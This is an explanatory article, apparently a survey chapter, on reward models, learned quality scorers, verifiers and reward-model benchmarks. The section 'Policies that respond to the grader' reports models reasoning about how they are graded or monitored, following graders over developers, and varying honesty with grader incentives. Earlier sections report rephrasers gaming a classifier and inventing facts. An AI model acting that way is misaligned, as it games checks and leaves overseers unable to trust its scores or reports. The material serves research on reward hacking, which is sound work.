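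Mathematicians scored an initial set of proofs, and the verifier earned rewards for matching their scores. But it could still give a bad proof the right score while inventing the faults. The team therefore used expert ratings of the verifier's analyses to train a meta-verifier, which judged whether the listed faults existed and justified the score. The verifier's reward became the product of its accuracy and the meta-verifier's rating. The average rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96 with no loss of accuracy. The meta-verifier supplied both these ratings and part of the reward, so the rise isn't independent evidence of improvement.

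The verifier then served as the reward model for a proof generator, which writes a proof and grades it. The proof's score counts for 76 percent of the reward and the quality of the self-assessment for 24 percent. A generator that writes a worthless proof earns nothing if it grades the proof as perfect, but it can earn 0.24 if it grades the proof as worthless and gives a convincing analysis.

As the generator improved, its errors became harder for people to find, so the team automated the labelling of new proofs. The verifier analyses each proof several times, and meta-verification checks every analysis that reports a fault. If it confirms enough of the analyses with the lowest score, the proof gets that score. If it confirms no reported fault, the proof gets a 1. The team discards the remaining proofs or sends them to experts. Suppose six of eight analyses find nothing wrong and two give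 a 0 for a missing step. If meta-verification confirms both and the required number is two, the label is 0, even though most analyses missed the fault.

This procedure replaced human labels entirely in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues report that the labels agreed well with expert judgements, but give no figures. Repeated analysis works well against random oversights. If each analysis has a 30 percent chance of catching a fault, the chance that eight independent ones all miss it is about 6 percent. Repetition doesn't help with a fault that the verifier never recognises. The generator may well miss the same faults, because its training starts from the verifier's weights, and each later verifier starts from a model that both generates and verifies.

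Unlike the Qwen2.5-Math report, *DeepSeekMath-V2* includes human grading of the reasoning. For each problem in three competitions, experts graded the proof the system had rated highest. They judged 20 of 24 problems fully solved, including 5 of 6 from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and all 20 proofs had passed 64 of 64 automatic checks. The claim that the model outperforms GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 easier problems is less well supported, because DeepSeek's own verifier graded all three models.

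## Rewards for rewriting web text before pretraining

Learned scores also affect the text used to pretrain base models. Much of the web is adverts, menus and spam, so developers train a classifier to score pages for quality and keep only the highest-scoring ones. According to *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025), the developers of most leading models do this. A newer approach is to train a language model to rewrite web pages, rewarding it for text that scores well.

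### Quality classifiers

The usual method, according to *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024), is to look for pages that resemble a reference set considered high quality. *Examining User-Friendly and Open-Sourced Large GPT Models* (2023) describes an early classifier whose reference set included Wikipedia and web books. More recent classifiers select for explanatory text. DCLM-fastText was trained to distinguish synthetic instructions with answers, and top-rated answers from a Reddit forum for simple explanations, from random web pages, according to *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026). The developers of FineWeb-Edu instead had Llama 3 70B rate pages for educational value and trained a small classifier to predict its ratings, according to *Train a Unified Multimodal Data Quality Classifier with Synthetic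 Data* (2025).

Unlike a preference-trained reward model, a quality classifier scores a page by itself, without a prompt, and nobody has to compare two texts to train it. It is also usually much smaller, because it may have to read trillions of tokens. But the two have more in common than this suggests. A classifier trained to tell reference pages from random ones learns, up to a constant,

log(p_ref(x) / p_web(x)),

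where p_ref(x) and p_web(x) are the probabilities of page x in the reference set and on the web at large. This has the same form as the reward that DPO learns from pairs written by two fixed models, and it too picks up whatever separates the two sets, whether or not it has anything to do with quality. The classifier is also a proxy, since what developers want is a better model at the end of pretraining.

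The ratio is high for pages that are common in the reference set and also for pages that are rare on the web. This fits the main finding of *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, that filtering improves benchmark results mainly by removing bad pages. The pages filtering keeps aren't especially close to the reference set, and in some experiments they made better training data than the reference set itself.

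### Labelling text instead of removing it

Filtering discards text along with anything useful a model could have learned from it. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) tried keeping all the text and labelling it according to its score. They split documents into sentences or lines, scored each one, and put one marker before those that scored above a threshold and another before the rest. The model learned what kind of text follows each marker. To get high-scoring text from the finished model, they prompted it with the marker for high scores.

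The three scorers were a toxicity classifier, a detector of personal information, and a counter of violations of a style guide for Python code. Despite the paper's title, none was trained on preference pairs. The researchers trained models with 124 million parameters on 3.3 billion tokens. Average toxicity was 0.0141 with ordinary pretraining and 0.0011 with markers. Markers gave the best overall trade-off of the five methods they tried, although filtering did better on code style. The same scorers labelled the training text and graded the results, so an insult that the toxicity classifier missed would not have counted in either place.

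Korbak's thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), cites a follow-up that got good results on toxicity by adding markers to only a fraction of the pretraining data. Since then, much of the effort has gone into changing the text itself. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) describes rewriting as the latest step after filtering, prompted by the shortage of usable web text. For one dataset, Nemotron-CC, developers had models rephrase two trillion tokens.

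### RePro's four rewards

Most rewriting relies on a prompt alone. In *RePro*, Yu and Xiong (2026) instead train the rewriting model, or rephraser, with reinforcement learning. They use "organic" to describe text taken directly from the web. Their pipeline has four steps.

1. They sample 72 billion tokens of web text from which simple rules have already removed junk and duplicates.
2. They score the pages with DCLM-fastText and keep the best tenth, 7.2 billion tokens.
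3. The rephraser rewrites the whole pool, and they keep the 7.2 billion tokens of rewritten text that DCLM-fastText scores highest.
4. They pretrain a new model on the two sets together.

The rephraser starts as Qwen3-4B or OLMo2-1B. It trains on 41,000 pages with GRPO, writing eight versions of each page. Each version's reward is a weighted sum of four parts.

| Part | Value | Weight |
|---|---|---|
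| Quality | DataMan score of the rewrite minus that of the original | 3 |
| Meaning | 1 if the BERTScore similarity to the original is at least 0.65, otherwise 0 | 1 |
| Structure | 1 if a prompted Qwen3-4B finds the formatting preserved, otherwise 0 | 1 |
| Length | 1 if the rewrite is at most 1.25 times as long as the original, otherwise 0 | 1 |

DataMan is a 1.5-billion-parameter language model that rates text on 13 criteria, such as coherence and topic focus, and gives an overall score of up to 5. BERTScore compares two texts using a language model's internal representations of their words.

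If DataMan rates a page 3, copying it earns 3 points, all for faithfulness. A faithful rewrite rated 4 earns 6, but so does a rewrite rated 5 that fails all three faithfulness tests, so the rewards discourage invention without ruling it out. In practice, the rewards work together. Rewriting raised the share of text with the top DataMan score from 20 percent to 60 percent, compared with 25 percent for the same model with only a prompt. Average BERTScore was also higher than with the prompt (0.75 against 0.69).

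### What the rewritten text is worth

Yu and Xiong pretrained models with 400 million and 1.4 billion parameters on 28.8 billion tokens, repeating the selected text as needed. They later trained 2.8-billion-parameter models on 55.9 billion tokens, selecting from twice as much text. The table gives average accuracy on 22 tasks, rescaled so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect result scores 100.

| Pretraining text | 400M | 1.4B | 2.8B |
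|---|---|---|---|
| Best organic text | 19.0 | 28.6 | 35.4 |
| Twice as much organic text from the same pool | 18.9 | 27.1 | not tested |
| Best organic text plus WRAP | 19.5 | 28.3 | 34.0 |
| Best organic text plus ProX | 19.6 | 29.0 | 35.7 |
| Best organic text plus ReWire | 20.1 | 29.0 | 35.6 |
| Best organic text plus RePro (Qwen3-4B) | 21.7 | 29.9 | 36.3 |
| Best organic text plus RePro (OLMo2-1B) | 21.7 | 29.7 | 36.7 |

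WRAP prompts a 7-billion-parameter model to paraphrase pages in the style of Wikipedia. ProX uses a small model to clean up pages with simple editing programs. ReWire prompts Llama 3.3 70B to plan an improved version of each page and then write it. RePro beat all three at every size. Training the OLMo2-1B version of RePro and rewriting the pool with it took 727 GPU-hours, compared with 63,360 for ReWire.

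The gain over organic text shrinks as the models grow. With the Qwen3-4B rephraser, it falls from 14 percent to 4.7 and then 2.5 percent. Training the largest models for longer increased the gain with the OLMo2-1B rephraser from 3.7 to 4.7 percent. But by then the organic-only model had gone through its text almost six times and the RePro model only three, so repetition may explain part of the difference. At 400 million parameters, the results are unlikely to be due to chance, because resampling the organic pool changed the baseline by only 0.05 points.

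The claim that RePro makes organic data go two to three times as far refers to the size of the whole training set relative to its organic part. With 1.4-billion-parameter models, adding 7.2 billion rewritten tokens to the 7.2 billion organic ones worked best, and adding 14.4 billion worked about as well, but adding 21.6 billion lowered the score. RePro's mix also beat organic text chosen from a pool four times as large, which is a more direct measure of its value.

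Yu and Xiong also compared RePro with what they call the strongest possible baseline, which trained on organic text with the same total computing power. This baseline scored 27.9, below both RePro (29.7) and the ordinary baseline (28.6), which used a quarter of the training tokens. It scored lower than the ordinary baseline because its longer run included worse pages. The comparison shows that training on lower-ranked organic text is a poor use of extra computing power, but it gives little evidence of how much computing power RePro saves.

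Rewritten text works best as a supplement to organic text. The 400-million-parameter models scored 20.2 when trained on RePro's text alone, 19.0 on organic text alone, and 21.7 on the two together. *Recycling the Web* (2025), which introduced ReWire, reports that its rewritten text alone did worse than the best raw text, but a mix of the two did as well as twice as much high-quality raw text.

It is less clear that reinforcement learning is necessary. Niklaus and colleagues used only prompts, and found that turning pages into mathematics problems or tables produced better training data than DCLM, the best web dataset they tested. Rephrasers larger than about a billion parameters brought little further benefit. Yu and Xiong tested one competing prompt, which has a 30-billion-parameter model turn good pages into questions and answers. It achieved about 70 percent of RePro's gain at the smallest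 size. Niklaus and colleagues found that the mathematics and table prompts both beat that question-and-answer prompt, so the best prompts might come even closer to RePro's gain.

### Good selectors and good rewards

Yu and Xiong chose DataMan as the quality reward, though DCLM-fastText looks like the natural choice. When they used different scores to pick 7.2 billion tokens of organic text for a 1.4-billion-parameter model, DCLM-fastText gave a result of 28.6, while DataMan gave 25.6, hardly better than the 25.0 from random selection.

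They then trained rephrasers with DCLM-fastText in place of DataMan. The reward quickly rose to a high value and stayed there, because the rephrasers had learned to write in an academic tone that the classifier scores highly. One source page lists five facts about the Gallipoli campaign of 1915, including the number of deaths for each nationality. The rephrased version begins "The text outlines five significant facts regarding Gallipoli" and mentions a detailed account of the casualties, but gives no figures.

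The classifier is a fastText model, which learns a value for each word or short phrase and, in effect, averages those values over the page. A writer can easily raise the average by swapping in phrases that are common in explanations, even without explaining anything.

The same weakness does little harm when the classifier selects among existing pages, because people who write in an explanatory tone usually have something to explain. If one page in a thousand has the tone without the content, such pages can make up at most 1 percent of the top-scoring tenth, even if the classifier gives them all the highest score. Selection can only concentrate what is already in the pool, whereas a rephraser trained to raise the classifier's score can learn to give every page the tone without the content. This also explains why RePro can safely use DCLM-fastText to choose among finished rewrites, since its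 rephraser wasn't trained to raise that classifier's score.

A selector also ranks pages about different subjects, whereas a reward in GRPO only compares rewrites of the same page, so the original's DataMan score cancels out. DataMan may therefore be poor at ranking pages by their value for pretraining but still good at telling a clear rewrite of a page from a muddled one. This is the same gap as the one between pooled and within-prompt accuracy, with pages in place of prompts.

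The other replacement Yu and Xiong tried was training influence, which estimates how much training on a text improves a partly trained model's performance on a reference set of tasks. In principle, this is much closer to what developers want. But the reward stayed low, then dropped to zero as the rephraser stopped rewriting. Yu and Xiong suggest that the signal was too fine-grained to learn from. GRPO may have made this worse, since it magnifies small differences in reward even when they are mostly noise.

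The evidence on these two rewards consists of reward curves and sample texts. Yu and Xiong did not pretrain models on the resulting rewrites, so the harm from the academic tone is plausible but unmeasured. They did measure the harm from another reward, which kept DataMan but removed the three faithfulness rewards. DataMan's score rose sharply, while the rewrites drifted from the originals in meaning, structure and length. A 400-million-parameter model trained on these rewrites scored 19.5, compared with 19.8 for one trained on text from an untrained rephraser with the same prompt and 21.7 for one trained on rewrites from the full reward. The pretrained model's accuracy serves as the gold score here, and optimising the proxy alone lowered it.

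In this experiment, the rewritten Gallipoli page grew into an essay with details that were not in the source, including a claim that the operation began on 19 May 1915, although the landings began on 25 April. The full reward also left some errors. RePro's version of the page keeps every figure, but it turns the list into paragraphs, adds a reference to "initial advances", and calls the deaths casualties, a term that usually includes the wounded.

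Weaker evidence also suggests that generated text can score well without being good training data. *It's All Training* (2026) reports that SYNTH, a synthetic dataset, had the highest average FineWeb-Edu classifier score among six English datasets. But in Niklaus and colleagues' comparison, models trained on SYNTH did worse than those trained on the three other synthetic datasets. The two studies had different aims, and the first scored only 100 documents per dataset.

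Influence later turned out to be usable in another form. In *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026), Yu and Xiong present SynPro, which rewards influence alongside quality and faithfulness. Measuring influence directly would mean training on each rewrite and testing the result. SynPro reverses the calculation by training the model on the reference tasks and checking how far its loss on the rewrite falls:

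influence = loss before the update − loss after the update.

Scoring a rewrite then takes only two passes through a model. The rephrasers could also already write well and faithfully when this reward was introduced, so they had less to learn. For a 400-million-parameter model with 0.8 billion organic tokens, SynPro's text was equivalent to three times as much fresh organic text as RePro's was. SynPro also reformats pages and updates its rephrasers during pretraining, so this advantage can't all be attributed to the influence reward. A rewrite might also earn this reward just by resembling the reference tasks, so the quality and faithfulness rewards still have a role.

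### A judge inside pretraining

In *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues at Meta (2026) used a judge during pretraining itself. They gave the beginnings of web documents to a 1.4-billion-parameter model that had already been through ordinary pretraining, and it wrote 16 continuations of 128 tokens for each. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, compared the continuations in pairs. The researchers then used DPO to train the smaller model to prefer the continuation with the most wins over the one with the fewest. Comparing each continuation with a single reference continuation took less compute but gave worse results.

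The judge preferred the trained model's continuations to the starting model's 86.3 percent of the time. The same judge, with the same instructions, also supplied the training reward, so this figure is hard to interpret. As a separate check, the average score on standard benchmarks rose from 47.6 to 50.8, while ordinary pretraining on the same dataset lowered it to 46.8. So the model improved, but by much less than the win rate suggests. In a version that rewarded factual accuracy, the score on one multiple-choice truthfulness test, which needs no judge, rose from 22.4 to 27.7.

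For safety, the team trained a smaller judge, based on Llama 3.1 8B, to assess both safety and quality. At first it tended to favour continuations that felt complete over those that fitted the context, but training on examples with known answers reduced this bias. The quality score matters even when safety is the goal, because meaningless text can be perfectly safe. A model trained on its own unjudged continuations, one per document, ended up producing safe but meaningless strings of words and symbols.

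## Measuring training progress with a reward model

Tan and colleagues were comparing finished models, so they could check their judge's win rate against standard benchmarks. Developers also want to track a policy while it trains, and a reward model can score it often enough to do this. The last stage of *Rufus-Air*, Amazon's open training recipe, is a well-documented example.

### The last stage of Rufus-Air

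Amazon's developers started from GLM-4.5-Air-Base, an open model with 106 billion parameters, and trained it in eight stages. They mostly left easily exploited rewards until late, so that the policy had less time to exploit them, and RLHF came last. The RLHF stage was meant to curb answer length, which had grown in earlier stages without making answers more useful, and to address harmful or incoherent answers, which no earlier reward had covered.

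The reward came from Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, an open Bradley–Terry model with 8 billion parameters. A penalty lowered the positive scores of overlong responses but left negative scores unchanged. This exception would make sense if the penalty multiplies the score by a factor below 1, since halving a score of −4 would raise it to −2.

The developers considered prompts from three public preference datasets. They removed pairs with missing or degenerate responses, then scored the rest with the Skywork model.

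| Dataset | Pairs left | Mean score, chosen | Mean score, rejected | Mean tokens, chosen | Mean tokens, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena Human Preference | 53,502 | 17.06 | 12.08 | 1,055 | 624 |
| HelpSteer3 | 29,506 | 9.60 | 2.95 | 439 | 373 |
| HH-RLHF | 75,815 | −4.23 | −8.41 | 79 | 73 |

Trial runs then produced three negative findings.

1. Training on all the HH-RLHF prompts, before the filter, noticeably damaged other abilities, especially coding and instruction following.
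2. HelpSteer3 has more varied tasks, but the reward model struggled to score them reliably. The reward rose slowly while scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse.
3. Prompts with complex instructions or tool use were unsuitable, because the reward model couldn't reliably judge whether a response met all the constraints.

The developers settled on the filtered HH-RLHF prompts and did not use the dataset's responses or labels in training. They give no figures for the failed runs, so the size of the damage is unknown. But the HelpSteer3 run shows that a reward model's scores can mislead. Of the three datasets, HelpSteer3 had the widest gap between the scores of chosen and rejected responses, which would normally suggest that the reward model could judge responses to those tasks well. The reward also rose during training, so a developer watching only that curve would have seen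 slow progress.

### What the held-out curve can detect

For the final run, the developers plotted the training reward, the mean response length and a held-out score. Every five steps, they had the policy answer prompts from Arena-Hard v2, a benchmark of difficult open-ended requests, and scored the answers with a reward model to get the held-out score. They released the checkpoint from iteration 29 but, in their account of the stage, don't explain how they chose it.

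Each checkpoint answered the same prompts, so prompt offsets cancel when comparing checkpoints. The Skywork model that scored these answers also supplied the training reward. If it overrates answers that begin by praising the question, the policy could learn this habit on HH-RLHF prompts and carry it over to Arena-Hard prompts, raising both the training reward and the Arena-Hard score. If the policy instead memorised high-scoring answers to particular training prompts, only the training reward would rise.

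| Measurement | Detects overfitting to the training prompts | Detects exploitation of the scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Training reward | No | No |
| Same scorer, new prompts | Yes | No |
| Different scorer, new prompts | Yes | Only where the new scorer doesn't share the fault |

A separately trained reward model would have made the curve more informative. The developers did use a different scorer for the final evaluation, in which Claude Sonnet 4 compared the policy's answers with those of an early version of GPT-4. The RLHF stage raised the win rate from 83.1 to 89.1 percent on Arena-Hard's difficult prompts and from 38.6 to 53.0 percent on its creative writing prompts. The official GLM-4.5-Air release still scored higher on creative writing, at 60.3 percent.

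These win rates are better evidence of improvement than the reward curve, but they rely on a single judge, which may share some of the Skywork model's preferences. They also come from the benchmark that the developers monitored during training, so if the developers chose the checkpoint by its held-out score, the win rates are slightly biased in that checkpoint's favour.

Most other abilities changed little during the run. Accuracy on the instruction-following test IFBench rose from 80.0 to 80.7 percent, and scores on two sets of competition mathematics problems changed by at most 1.25 points. Scores on two of three search benchmarks changed by at most 0.1 points, while the score on the third, Seal-0, fell from 54.0 to 51.4.

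### Length and style bias

In all three preference datasets, the chosen responses were longer on average than the rejected ones, by 8 percent in HH-RLHF, 18 percent in HelpSteer3 and 69 percent in Arena Human Preference. A reward model trained on comparisons like these can learn to reward length itself, and may also learn to reward headings, bullet points or a confident tone.

A reward model has a length bias if its score rises with length even when the added text contributes nothing, and a style bias if its score rises with a change of presentation that makes the answer no better. A preference for longer answers isn't always a bias, since the extra text may contain a step that the reader needs.

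Either bias can make a policy seem to improve when it doesn't. Suppose a reward model adds 0.5 points for every 100 tokens, whatever they contain. During training, the mean response grows from 400 to 600 tokens and the mean score rises by 1.5. The extra length accounts for 1.0 of this, so better answers account for at most 0.5.

Plotting response length next to the score, as Amazon's developers did, shows when length might be inflating the score. Correcting for this is harder. To estimate the effect of length alone, a developer can pad answers without adding content and score them again. This is better than measuring how much the score rises with length across ordinary responses, because subtracting that amount would also remove credit for useful detail.

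### RewardBench and RewardBench 2

Developers usually judge a reward model by its benchmark results. RewardBench, the first benchmark for reward models, uses pairs of better and worse responses. Its main categories are chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning, and a fifth category draws on earlier test sets. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (2024) reports that ArmoRM scored 89.0 overall, with 96.9 on chat and 97.3 on reasoning, but only 76.8 on difficult chat.

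Scores above 90 soon became common, which left little room to distinguish the best models. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder successor, on which models score about 20 points lower on average. It uses new prompts collected from people, whereas most other benchmarks reuse prompts from tests of language models. With reused prompts, a reward model's score might seem to predict results on those tests only because the prompts are the same.

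RewardBench 2 also requires a model to pick the best of several responses instead of the better of two, which lowers scores even when the content is no harder. A reward model that ranks a good response above a bad one 90 percent of the time would pick the one good response out of four only 73 percent of the time (0.9³) if its errors were independent. Part of the 20-point drop may therefore come from this change in format rather than from harder content.

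*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested a wide range of models, including the one Amazon later used, on both versions of RewardBench and five other benchmarks. The last column below averages the six benchmarks other than the original RewardBench.

| Reward model or judge | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 | Average of the other six |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 95.1 | 76.5 | 70.2 |
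| LDL-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 95.0 | 72.5 | 67.0 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 93.7 | 78.2 | 76.9 |
| ArmoRM (8B) | 90.4 | 66.5 | 63.5 |
| GPT-4o as a judge | 86.7 | 64.9 | 67.7 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 85.2 | 61.3 | 68.6 |

The smallest model in the table scores lowest on both versions of RewardBench, yet its average on the six benchmarks is higher than that of a 27-billion-parameter model that scored 95.0 on the original RewardBench. The comparison comes from the developers of the Skywork models, but the pattern isn't limited to their models. Across 31 open reward models, Liu and colleagues found that those scoring over 90 on RewardBench didn't consistently do better elsewhere than those scoring about 80. One reason may be that the models lack variety. Of the top 20 on RewardBench, 16 used the same base model, directly or indirectly, or had very similar training data.

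A reward model also helped to choose the Skywork models' training data. In the first stage, people labelled some preference pairs, and the developers used them to test the current reward model. For each pair, they then retrieved similar ones from a large pool of public preference pairs whose labels they had not yet verified. If the model gave the correct response a probability p of winning, they retrieved eight pairs when p was 0.5 or lower, and 8 × (1 − p), rounded up, otherwise. For example, they retrieved three pairs when p was 0.7 and one when it was 0.95. Language models then relabelled the retrieved pairs, using similar human-labelled pairs as examples.

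This uses the reward model efficiently because it directs labelling towards the model's known weaknesses. The second stage brought the total to 26 million pairs and used no further human labels. It kept pairs without relabelling them if the reward model's confidence in the existing label was high enough. A wrongly labelled pair could pass this check if the model made the same mistake as the original label, such as favouring the longer response.

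### Whether a benchmark score predicts usefulness

Malik and colleagues report that RewardBench 2 scores correlate highly with downstream performance in both best-of-n and reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues cite several studies that found weak or even inverse correlations between benchmark scores and usefulness, but those studies looked at the original RewardBench, so the findings don't directly conflict. A harder benchmark with fresh prompts could plausibly predict usefulness better, though the evidence comes from the people who built it.

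A reward model's benchmark accuracy should be more strongly linked to results with best-of-n than with reinforcement learning, because best-of-n chooses among responses that the starting policy already writes, which tend to resemble those in a benchmark. Reinforcement learning gradually produces responses unlike any in the benchmark, and the reward model's accuracy on the original responses may not carry over to them. Malik and colleagues acknowledge that progress on benchmarks hasn't made reward models correspondingly more effective in practice, and that simpler methods without a separate reward model often reportedly work better.

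Neither benchmark directly tests whether a reward model can track progress, which requires correctly ranking successive versions of one policy, including versions trained against the reward model's own scores. Developers could test this by saving several checkpoints, having people compare the checkpoints' answers, and checking whether the reward model ranks the checkpoints in the same order as people do.

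### Auditing what a score contains

Two reward models can have similar benchmark results but quite different preferences. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) compares the preferences of ten open reward models, nine of which were in the top 20 on RewardBench. Each model scored every token in its vocabulary as an answer to the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama 3 models have vocabularies of about 128,000 tokens, and the Gemma models about 256,000.

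Two models from the same developer gave very different rankings. The one based on Gemma 2 scored "LOVE" highest and slurs and words for violence lowest. The one based on Llama 3.2 scored "freedom" highest and gave its lowest scores mostly to fragments of computer code, but "homosexuals" had the second-lowest score in its entire vocabulary. Christian and colleagues suggest that words for minority groups appear disproportionately often in rejected training examples, and that reward models therefore learn to give the words themselves low scores.

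All ten rankings were positively correlated, but to very different degrees. Models with similar ranks on RewardBench agreed more closely, and sharing a base model increased agreement further. The reward models also tended to overrate common words. Single-word answers are an unusual test, so these results don't show how large the errors would be for full responses. Still, the differences between reward models mean that a developer can't switch from one to another mid-run and treat the new scores as a continuation of the old curve. Two reward models agreeing that a policy has improved is also weaker evidence if they share a base model.

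In *Reward Auditor*, Zang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested reward models on full responses by making changes that should not affect which response is preferred. Five changes affected the prompt, such as typing errors or an irrelevant web link, and five affected the responses. For each preference pair, they calculated the Bradley–Terry probability that the better response wins, before and after the change. The effect size is the average drop in this probability divided by the standard deviation of the drops.

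Suppose four pairs have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9, and a change lowers them to 0.8, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.7. The drops are 0.1, 0, 0.1 and 0.2, with a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.082, so the effect size is about 1.2. Accuracy is 100 percent in both cases, so an ordinary benchmark wouldn't show the loss of confidence. To test whether a drop could be due to chance, Zang and colleagues randomly flipped the signs of the drops many times and counted how often the result was at least as extreme as the real one.

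The table gives their results on chat prompts for the five changes to the responses. The middle column shows how many models lost a statistically significant amount of confidence.

| Change to the responses | Models affected, of 26 | Effect size for Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | 22 | 0.44 |
| Synonyms for key words | 20 | 0.35 |
| Translation plus more detail and Markdown formatting | 11 | 0.08 (not significant) |
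| Markdown formatting | 9 | −0.11 (not significant) |
| More length and detail | 4 | −0.20 (not significant) |

The Skywork model that Amazon used is among the more robust. None of the changes to the prompt affected it significantly, whereas another Skywork model, built on Llama 3.1, had significant drops for six of the ten. Zang and colleagues write that 21 of the 26 models were vulnerable to changes in both the prompt and the responses, but the significant results they list for chat show 15 vulnerable to both and another seven only to changes in the responses.

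The result for length doesn't show that the Skywork model is free of length bias. The formula compares altered versions of both responses in a pair, so the test measures whether the model still scores the better response higher when both are longer. A model that added the same bonus to every long response would pass, because the bonus cancels within each pair. But that bonus would still raise a progress curve as the policy's answers grew longer.

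Zang and colleagues also tested whether their audit predicts training results. They chose five reward models with few problems and five with many, and used each to train one policy on clean data and another on altered data. GPT-5 then compared the two policies. The worse a reward model did in the audit, the worse its altered-data policy did against its clean-data policy, with a rank correlation of −0.88. This supports the audit, although choosing models from the two extremes tends to make a correlation stronger than it would be across typical models.

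ArmoRM should be easier to inspect because it predicts 19 labelled attributes, such as helpfulness and safety, before combining them into one score. An informal test in 2026 measured how often each attribute's score agreed with people's choices, with a pass mark of 65 percent. On 800 pairs from HH-RLHF, only readability passed, and the helpfulness score agreed with people's choices 43 percent of the time. But 17 of the 19 attributes passed on RewardBench, and 18 passed on pairs built from the ratings in HelpSteer2.

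Much of this difference probably comes from the data. HH-RLHF mixes pairs in which annotators chose the more helpful response with pairs in which they chose the less harmful one. A response that helps with a dangerous request should get a high helpfulness score even when annotators rejected it as harmful. The verbosity score was right on 39 percent of the HH-RLHF pairs, compared with 95 percent of HelpSteer2 pairs selected to differ mainly in verbosity.

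Even on suitable data, ArmoRM's attribute scores overlapped. On pairs selected to differ mainly in helpfulness, its safety score ranked the more helpful response first more often than its helpfulness score did. A rise in the safety score during training could therefore mean that the policy is becoming more helpful rather than safer.

Looking inside a reward model hasn't yet provided a reliable alternative. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026), a software library for this purpose, includes a tool that splits the final score into the amount each part of the network adds. A second tool replaces a part's activity on one response in a pair with its activity on the other and measures how much the score changes. Across about 695 pairs, the two tools' results were essentially uncorrelated for ArmoRM (−0.03) and somewhat negatively correlated for an older Skywork model (−0.26). A part that seems to contribute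 a lot to the score may therefore have little effect when altered, possibly because other parts compensate.

### Policies that respond to the grader

A policy can exploit a reward model without being aware that it is scored, because training reinforces whatever scores well. Some policies also reason about the scoring. In March 2026, OpenAI researchers reported that o3 and newer models reasoned more about how their work might be graded or monitored as reinforcement learning on capabilities continued. Longer reasoning doesn't fully explain the increase, which also appeared in tests where the length of the reasoning hardly changed.

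Written reasoning doesn't always match what a model does, so researchers at OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research measured behaviour instead. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes their three-step procedure.

1. They choose two mutually exclusive ways of doing a task, such as building a list in Python with a loop or with a compact expression called a comprehension.
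2. They fine-tune one copy of the model on invented articles and textbooks in which graders reward comprehensions but OpenAI's leadership prefers loops. They fine-tune a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed.
3. They give both copies the same tasks and subtract the second copy's rate of comprehensions from the first copy's.

If the first copy uses comprehensions in 70 percent of cases and the second in 40 percent, the grader gap is 30 points. A positive gap means the model tends to follow the grader over the leadership. Giving the two authorities opposite preferences matters because documents that only praised comprehensions might make the model use them more for other reasons, such as a belief that users like them too.

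In o3 checkpoints from before safety training, the grader gap tended to grow as reinforcement learning continued. The gaps between other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, stayed comparatively small. The researchers also ran a test in which the model had to promise not to use a restricted tool and could finish its task only by breaking the promise. The later checkpoint's honesty depended much more than the earlier one's on whether the documents claimed that graders reward honesty or task completion.

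To validate the method, Højmark and colleagues applied it to a version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to exploit its rewards. The grader gap for comprehensions was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model. However, the main evidence still comes from one training run of a model that is no longer current, and the researchers gave the model unusually explicit information about what graders want. It is unclear how strongly the same tendency affects ordinary training runs, including shorter ones like the RLHF stage of Rufus-Air.

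If a policy tends to work out what its grader rewards, a higher score is weaker evidence of progress, because the policy may have improved at that rather than at the task. New prompts don't separate these explanations, and a different scorer may not either, because the policy can adapt to whatever it thinks that scorer rewards. Its good behaviour might then disappear when it believes nobody is grading it. Højmark and colleagues recommend testing checkpoints for this during training, since a well-intentioned policy and a reward-seeking one can behave identically when graded.

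## Predicting which machine-learning idea will work

The reward models discussed so far score things that already exist, such as a response, a web page or a checkpoint's answers, but researchers have also trained models to judge an idea before anyone runs the experiment. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict which of two machine-learning ideas would do better on a set of benchmarks, and proposed using it as a reward model for idea generators. Such forecasts could save a lot of work. In one study that the paper drew on for testing, researchers spent an average of 103 hours implementing each idea.

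### Turning papers into labelled pairs

Each example has a research goal, descriptions of two ideas, and a label for the winner. The goal might be to get a chatbot to answer requests it should refuse, and the ideas might be two ways to do that. Wen and colleagues built the examples from conference papers on language processing, machine learning, computer vision and robotics, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet for most of the extraction.

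1. The model read each paper's results tables and extracted the goal, the ideas and their scores.
2. It summarised each idea without mentioning any results. For a baseline, an existing method that a paper compares itself with, it summarised the paper that introduced the method, because papers often describe their baselines briefly and sometimes unfairly.
3. The researchers paired ideas only within the same paper, since two papers may test methods under different conditions.
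4. The idea that won on more benchmarks got the label. The researchers dropped ties and pairs with fewer than three benchmarks.

The label does not reflect the size of each win, so an idea that leads by 0.1 points on two benchmarks and trails by 10 on a third counts as the better one.

Sixteen students then checked the test pairs against the papers. The most common mistake was reading a metric backwards, such as treating a higher error as better. Over four rounds of cross-checking, the share of labels they found to be wrong fell from 11 to 2.5 percent. Nobody checked the 6,000 training pairs by hand.

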